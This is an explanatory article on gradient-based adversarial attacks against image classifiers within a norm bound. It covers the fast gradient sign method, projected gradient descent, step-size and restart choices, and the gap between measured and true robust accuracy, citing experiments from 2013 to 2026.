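# Gradient-based adversarial attacks within a norm bound, and why defending against them remains an open problem

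## Models, gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would hardly notice the alteration or would not mind it. The input can be a photograph, a sound recording, an email or a program file. The most important attacks for measuring a model's robustness are gradient-based. The attacker calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error, and alters the input accordingly. To compare models, researchers set a limit in advance on the size of the alteration, or perturbation. This limit is called the norm bound, or budget.

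The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Two papers from 2013 gave the problem its present form. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of classifier. That December, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". Its best-known figure shows ordinary photographs with barely visible changes, all of which AlexNet, a leading image network of the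 time, labelled as ostriches.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. It passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic that use adjustable weights θ, and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

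Suppose the logits for a picture of a cat are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so here it is 0.17. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the probability of cat drops to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05 and the model classifies the picture as a dog.

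The attacker wants to change the model's answer but works on the loss, because the answer stays at cat until it suddenly switches to dog, while the loss rises gradually, so the attacker can tell which small changes help. However, a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. In the example, if the cat probability were 0.35 and dog and ship shared the rest equally, the loss would be the same 1.05 but the answer would still be correct.

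*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), explains that training a model and attacking it use the same calculation but hold different things fixed. In training, the developer holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In an attack, the attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the gradient with respect to the input has 3,072 entries, one for each number in the image.

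A perturbation's direction matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero with perturbations that averaged about 0.06 per pixel on the 0 to 1 scale. With random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the networks still classified 51% of them correctly.

### Two forms of the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the fixed-budget form of the problem its standard statement. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

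maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is a valid image.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had already built an attack that changed a malicious file step by step along the gradient to lower the score that marked it as malicious. Whenever a step went past the permitted distance, they moved the file back to the edge of the permitted region. They argued that an attacker should use the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong, because a slight shift in the defender's threshold would defeat an attack that stopped just across the decision boundary.

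The twin problem drops the budget and asks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to a changed answer and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model give a chosen wrong label. A condition such as "the label must be ostrich" is hard for an optimiser to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, ostrich), where the constant c sets how much weight to give a small perturbation relative to getting the chosen label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and searched over values of c for an image close to the original that the model labelled ostrich. Because a neural network's loss has many local minima, this method finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest.

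Attack designers still divide into these two camps, as *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes. The smallest-perturbation form gives more information per image. A tester who knows the smallest successful perturbation for each test image can work out the model's accuracy under attack at any budget ε by counting the images that need more than ε. A fixed-budget attack gives the result for only one value of ε, so the tester must run it again for each new value.

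### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Four measures of size are in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. (Mathematicians would not call it a norm, but the name has stuck.) The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square each change, add the squares and take the square root. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Take a greyscale image of four pixels with brightness 100, 150, 200 and 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, and three ways of altering it:

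| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, +10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An L∞ budget of 4 allows the first two changes but not the third, while an L0 budget of 1 allows only the third. The norm therefore affects what the perturbation looks like. An L0 attack leaves a few conspicuous pixels, while an L∞ attack spreads a faint texture over the whole picture because its budget limits each pixel separately. On the 0 to 1 scale, all the entries except those for L0 are divided by 255, which is why budgets are often written as fractions such as 8/255.

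Most results on images come from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The usual budgets are L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. These are the budgets used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. At L∞ 8/255, each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2 steps each, or a single value by half the full range. A perturbation that moves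 every value by the full 8 steps has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, so results under the two norms are not directly comparable.

Papers often describe such perturbations as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this claim in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* by showing 330 people bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels altered by L∞ attacks. The participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more often than not, and spotted over 80% of those at 8/255. These rates probably overestimate what a casual viewer would notice, because the participants knew what to look for, had seen examples, and saw each photograph in five versions. Even so, the study is the closest evidence for the ImageNet budget, and it indicates that a change of 4/255 is usually visible to someone looking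 for it.

CIFAR-10 images are coarse thumbnails, and *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats even a perturbation of 16/255 as barely detectable in them. It says the object becomes hard to recognise at about 30/255, though this rests on the researchers' own viewing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found problems at 8/255. Three members of the team looked at images that had fooled a strongly defended model at that budget, and some did look like another class. The team estimated that people would label only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly.

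There is less evidence from human observers for the L2 norm. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts accepted, by majority vote, an L2 perturbation of 2 and an L∞ perturbation of 16/255 as imperceptible. The images came from election systems, and an L2 figure does not carry over to images of another size. If the CIFAR-10 L2 budget is spread evenly, each value changes by about 2 steps, which is within the range that participants in the bird study mostly missed.

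A norm is a rough proxy for what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that for most images the shift is a large perturbation in all of these norms. For sound, researchers usually state the distortion in decibels relative to the recording.

### What the attacker knows and wants

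A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers start with that much, but the assumption lets testers examine the worst case, and a defence that depends on secrecy may fail when the secret gets out. Attackers who know less can also be effective. Biggio and colleagues compared two hypothetical attackers of a PDF classifier. One had the classifier itself, while the other had only 100 files, labelled by querying the classifier, and used them to train a substitute. The second attacker evaded detection almost as often as the first. The second attack is a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and then tried on another.

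A targeted attack forces a particular wrong answer, as in the ostrich example. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. It is easier because one could run a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keep the closest result, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The main CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench uses untargeted attacks. Older security papers may use these terms differently. Biggio and Roli, for example, reserve "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or set of samples, and they call the two kinds of attack described here "error-specific" and "error-generic".

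### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model gets right. Ideally, we would also know the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget, but nobody can compute this exactly for a model of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that the running time of every known method explodes as the problem grows. Published robust accuracy figures measure something weaker, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after the strongest attack tried.

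If a model gets 90 of 100 test images right and an attack finds successful perturbations for 40 of those 90, the model's measured robust accuracy is 50%. The true figure cannot be higher, because anyone can check the 40 perturbed images by running the model on them, but it can easily be lower. If a second attack succeeds on 6 of the remaining 50 images, the measured figure drops to 44%, although the model has not changed. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly chosen step size or too few steps will make that bound misleadingly high.

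A mathematical proof can give a lower bound. If someone proves for 30 of the images that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct answer, the true figure is at least 30%, whatever attacks people invent later. This proven share is called the certified accuracy. In the example, the true figure is between 30% and 44%, and readers need both numbers to see how wide the gap is. RobustBench reports only upper bounds, on the grounds that they are usually much closer to the true figure. Lower bounds from proofs are often far too low, especially for models that were not trained with such proofs in mind.

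In the 2013 experiments on PDF files, the plain gradient attack gave a loose upper bound on the robustness of neural networks, which made them look much more secure than they were. The attack evaded a linear classifier almost every time after adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file, but it had little success against the networks. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. They then added a term to the attack's objective that drew each malicious file towards the features of legitimate ones. This gave the attack a direction to follow in the flat regions, and many files that the networks had previously caught now evaded detection.

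## Attacking in one step with the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is the simplest gradient-based attack. It computes the gradient once and changes the image by the full amount the norm bound allows in a single step. It needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, whereas the earlier L-BFGS attack had to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

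### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible within the budget. A deep network's loss is too complicated to maximise exactly, so FGSM replaces it with its linear approximation around the original image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and n is the number of inputs. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to +ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. In one line:

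δ = ε · sign(g)

The approximate loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Finally, the attacker clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1. The clipped step is still the best one for the linear approximation, because each pixel has moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss.

Under an L2 budget the inputs share a single allowance, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as g:

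δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

The approximate loss then rises by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. The 2014 paper used only the L∞ norm. For other norms, the formula omits the sign function and researchers call the attack the fast gradient method, as *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains.

Suppose an image has three inputs and the gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), which has length 0.7. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, the step is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01) and the approximate loss rises by 0.011. With an L2 budget of 0.01, the step is about (+0.0086, −0.0043, +0.0029) and the approximate loss rises by 0.007. The L∞ step moves the third input as far as the first, although the loss is three times as sensitive to the first.

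For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often used the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target.

Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. It shifts almost every pixel by the full ε, even when a tenth of that would have changed the model's prediction.

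### Why small changes add up

Consider a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images. It multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive score is correct and a negative score is wrong. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the score for a particular image is +1.0. (Assume that no pixel is close enough to 0 or 1 for clipping to matter.)

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.031, or about 0.0006, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 1.93.

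| Perturbation | Typical change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255, signs chosen from the gradient | −1.93 | −0.93 |
| L∞ 8/255, random signs | ±0.035 | about +1.0 |
| L2 0.5, along the gradient | −0.55 | +0.45 |

Random signs mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 55 here, so random signs shift the score by 55 × 0.0006, or about 0.035. All the weights have the same size, so the L2 attack pushes in the same direction as the L∞ attack. It fails only because its budget allows a much shorter step.

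Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general form. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so changes that small should not affect a sensible classifier's output. But in a linear classifier with enough inputs, they can add up to a large change in the score. If the average size of a weight is m and each input can change by at most ε, the best perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even when ε stays fixed.

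A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image. If the weights stayed the same size, the aligned shift would grow 49-fold to about 94, and the random shift sevenfold to about 0.24. A classifier with more inputs would normally have smaller weights, so these figures overstate the growth. But if the weights shrank just enough to keep the random shift constant, the aligned shift would still grow sevenfold.

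The attacker does not need the exact direction either. In the 3,072-input example, an attacker who got only 76% of the signs right would bring the score down to about zero. This helps explain why a perturbation computed on one model often works on another, since the two models' gradients only have to agree in sign on enough of the inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Before 2014, researchers had suspected that extreme non-linearity and overfitting were the cause. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such components make training easier. The rectified linear unit, for example, passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, a perturbation designed for a linear model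 should also fool a deep network.

### The 2014 experiments

The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda. The team applied FGSM to GoogLeNet, Google's ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, roughly one brightness step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence (the probability it assigned to that label). It labelled the altered image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the figure's caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change acts on the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore erase the attack.

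The panda is a single illustration. The error rates over test sets are better evidence:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
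| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A shallow softmax classifier is a single linear layer followed by the softmax. Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned centre, so it is far from linear.

The MNIST budget is eight times the 8/255 now commonly used for CIFAR-10. The team justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits. The team's CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it has no direct equivalent on the 0 to 1 scale.

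Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, had an error rate of only 1.6% on the unaltered digits. FGSM is exact for this model because the loss, though curved, depends on the image only through a linear score and always rises as the score for the correct answer falls. The perturbation that lowers this score most therefore also raises the loss most. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer exact, because a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

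Several other results in the paper fit the linear explanation. When the team moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Maxout networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, as one would expect if random directions have little effect. The team also tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on images designed to fool a maxout network. Among images that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3%. This suggests that much of what the maxout network had learned resembled a linear classifier.

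The experiments show that a linear approximation is good enough to fool these networks. They are weaker evidence that linearity is the main cause of their vulnerability, and later researchers have proposed rival explanations.

### When one step is enough

One step is enough to show that a model is not robust. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 99.2% clean accuracy, and FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut this to 6.4%. FGSM is weak by current standards, but it still works well on models not trained to resist attacks, so it makes a good first check.

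A single step can also do well in transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues tested perturbed images that had fooled one copy of Inception v3, a later Google image network, on a second copy trained from a different random start. At a budget of 16/255, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second copy, compared with 46% for an untargeted attack that took many small steps. But FGSM fooled the first copy less often, and when the team counted all the perturbed images, the second copy's error rates were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%.

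Speed matters most in training, where a developer may have to attack every training image repeatedly. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training the same CIFAR-10 network took 2.34 hours with a ten-step attack and 0.89 hours with an improved one-step attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was almost the same, at 48.3% and 48.4% respectively. But one-step training can fail abruptly, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls a central obstacle. The risk depends on the setting. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), one-step training from scratch with a budget of 8 collapsed, while fine-tuning at the same budget remained stable. The two experiments used different network designs, however.

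### When one step misleads

The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. If the loss curves, a direction that looks best at the start may be poor by the edge of the budget, and a single large step can jump over the region where the model is wrong. Kurakin and colleagues' results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images show both the overshooting and a more serious problem. Both attacks in the table aimed at the least likely class, and the figures are the percentages of images that Inception v3 still classified correctly:

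| Training and attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one step | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary training, many steps | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Trained on one-step attacks, one step | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Trained on one-step attacks, many steps | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

In the first row, accuracy rises from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. The longer step must have missed wrong answers that a shorter one would have found. A tester can reduce this problem with little extra computation by trying several step lengths along the same direction and keeping the most damaging result.

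The last two rows show the more serious problem. At 8/255, the network trained on one-step attacks seems almost unaffected by a single step, with 74.5% accuracy, but many small steps reduce its accuracy to 3.0%. A tester who used only the one-step attack would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, investigated why. On 1,000 test images, one step against an ordinary Inception v3 reached on average only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. Against the network trained on one-step attacks, it reached 7%. The cosine between the two perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the other. The trained network's loss was sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient at the image pointed in a useless direction,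 although it was not small. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial inputs.

The team's remedy was to spend half the budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient step from the new position. At a budget of 16/256, this raised the ordinary network's error from 69.6% to 80.0%, and the trained network's from 26.6% to 64.8%. On the trained network, starting with a random step even worked better than starting with a gradient step from the original image, since two successive gradient steps gave an error of only 58.3%.

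A model can even appear more accurate under a one-step attack than on clean images. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked at 8/255. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and advised testers to compute the step from the model's predicted label instead.

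Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and recorded when its accuracy under one-step and multi-step attacks diverged. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, although the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero. After the collapse, measured accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so a few extra steps were not enough to reveal the damage.

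The gap can also be large in models with no such collapse. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a multi-step attack, and at a budget of 8/255 it classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 45.8% under a 20-step attack. They also pointed to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

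## Attacking in many steps with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. It recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can change direction where the loss surface curves. PGD is the usual white-box attack for testing a model within a norm bound, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are variants of it.

### The algorithm

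The attacker sets four numbers: the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps T and the number of random starts R. For an image x with correct label y and an L∞ budget, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose each entry of δ at random between −ε and +ε, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Project δ back onto the budget if the step has taken it outside.
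5. Clip any pixel of x + δ that has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. If the model now gives a wrong answer, stop and keep this image. Otherwise return to line 2, until T steps have passed.
7. If all T steps fail, return to line 1 and try a new random start, up to R starts in total.

The image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every starting point. Under an L2 budget, line 3 instead adds α · g / ‖g‖, as *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes.

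Projection moves the perturbation to the nearest point within the budget. Under the L∞ norm, the attacker cuts any entry above +ε down to +ε and raises any entry below −ε to −ε. Under the L2 norm, if the length ‖δ‖ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖. Take a perturbation of three pixels, in brightness steps:

| Budget | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
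| L∞ 8 | (2, −6, 9), largest change 9 | (2, −6, 8) |
| L2 5.5 | (2, −6, 9), length 11 | (1, −3, 4.5) |

The L∞ projection alters only the third entry, which slightly changes the direction of the perturbation. The L2 projection keeps the direction and halves the length. The clipping in line 5 cannot push the perturbation over budget under either norm, because the original pixel already lies between 0 and 1 and clipping can only move the altered pixel closer to it.

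Most of this algorithm was in use before it was called PGD. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step and clips the image to the budget and the pixel range each time. Kurakin and colleagues changed each colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16, enough to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. Their method starts from the original image, whereas Mądry and colleagues started from random points. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, still treats the basic iterative method as L∞ PGD without the random start.

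### An example with two variables

Suppose a perturbation has only two entries, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is:

L = a + b − 3ab

The gradient is (1 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the origin, which represents the unaltered image, the loss is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1), which suggests increasing both entries. FGSM takes one full step to (1, 1), where the loss is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the attack has reduced the model's error.

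Steps of 0.25 from the origin do a little better. The first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.31 and both entries of the gradient are positive. The second reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both entries are negative. The third step therefore returns to (0.25, 0.25), and the attack alternates between these two points forever. Shorter steps would not solve the problem, because the two entries of the gradient are always equal when a = b. The attack never leaves that diagonal, where the loss never exceeds 1/3.

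A start at (0.3, −0.2) lies off the diagonal, and the same step size now reaches the maximum in six steps:

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |

The first step moves b in the wrong direction, and the second gradient corrects it. At steps 3 and 6, the projection cuts off the part of the step that exceeds the budget.

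A random start does not guarantee success. About 12% of random starts in this square end in a similar cycle, because a and b pass 1/3 at the same step. Attackers use restarts because two independent starts both fail only about 1.4% of the time.

### What 100,000 random starts found

To test how much the starting point matters on real images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, letting every run continue until the loss levelled off. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained on PGD attacks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points within the budget would be. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height.

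From this they conjectured that no other first-order attack (one that relies only on gradients) would find much higher peaks than PGD. If so, a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but argued that first-order attacks would struggle to find them.

Peaks of similar height can still differ in whether the model's answer is right. The team's own results for an MNIST network trained on PGD, at a budget of 0.3, show that extra starts continued to find errors:

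| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The figures are robust accuracies. Running the attack from twenty starting points lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps, although the histograms suggest that the losses hardly differed. A slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted class of an image close to the decision boundary.

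The team's comparison with another gradient-based attack was consistent with the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, their network was 45.8% accurate under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% accurate under 30 steps with a loss designed by Carlini and Wagner. But the comparison covered only one other attack on one network, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all first-order attacks.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

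A random start can put a pixel at one edge of the budget when the best position is at the other, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, that means at least eight steps, and more if the gradient changes sign along the way.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps are too short. On network-traffic data, PGD was weaker at a step size of 0.01, grew stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM only at about 0.05. The original step size was the largest budget divided by the number of steps, so an input could move the full distance only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. The paper describes the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

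Steps that are too long overshoot, as in the two-variable example. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) compared fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models. A step of ε/4 was best on average, but the best size varied by model.

Their solution, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-step attack, these checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

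- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. Long early steps explore the permitted region, and shorter later steps refine the best result. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement in each update.

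With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of the 43 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the best fixed-step version. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that its step size doesn't have to be tuned for each model.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, dispute even this advantage and report that fixed-step PGD is often stronger. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues kept 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD but 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. However, Croce and Hein measured 61.74% under Auto-PGD for the same model, with the same budget and kind of loss. The two Auto-PGD results differ by more than seven points, which suggests that the teams ran the attack differently,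 so the comparison does not show that fixed steps are better.

Doldo and colleagues' findings on the number of steps are more useful. A common recommendation is to run at least 1,000 steps per image, which takes a lot of compute. They found that fixed-step PGD often falls into a cycle on images where it cannot fool the model. Each step depends only on the current position, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same path. A tester can stop there without changing the result. This cut the number of steps by between 42% and 96% on 10 of 12 defended models, and by less than 2% on the other two. The method does not work with momentum or a changing step size, because the next step then depends on more than the current position.

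All the cycles they observed lay on the boundary of the budget, where the gradient step moves the perturbation outwards and the projection moves it back. The two-variable example cycles in the interior, so it is simpler than what usually happens with images.

When PGD succeeded, it needed a median of only two or three steps, although a few images took many more. Three popular attack libraries still ran every step because they did not check for success along the way. Checking saves time and prevents the attack from moving past a successful image and returning a failed one.

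Extra restarts made little difference in these tests. Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a new random point whenever it found a cycle, with the total capped at 500 steps per image. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. Restarts mattered more for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where the norm bound was much larger, at 0.3.

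The path of an attack can help a tester judge whether the attack has had enough steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step attacks on small networks that classify images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The ordinary network typically failed after the first step, while a network trained on attacks with a budget of 0.2 kept classifying many images correctly through all 20 steps.

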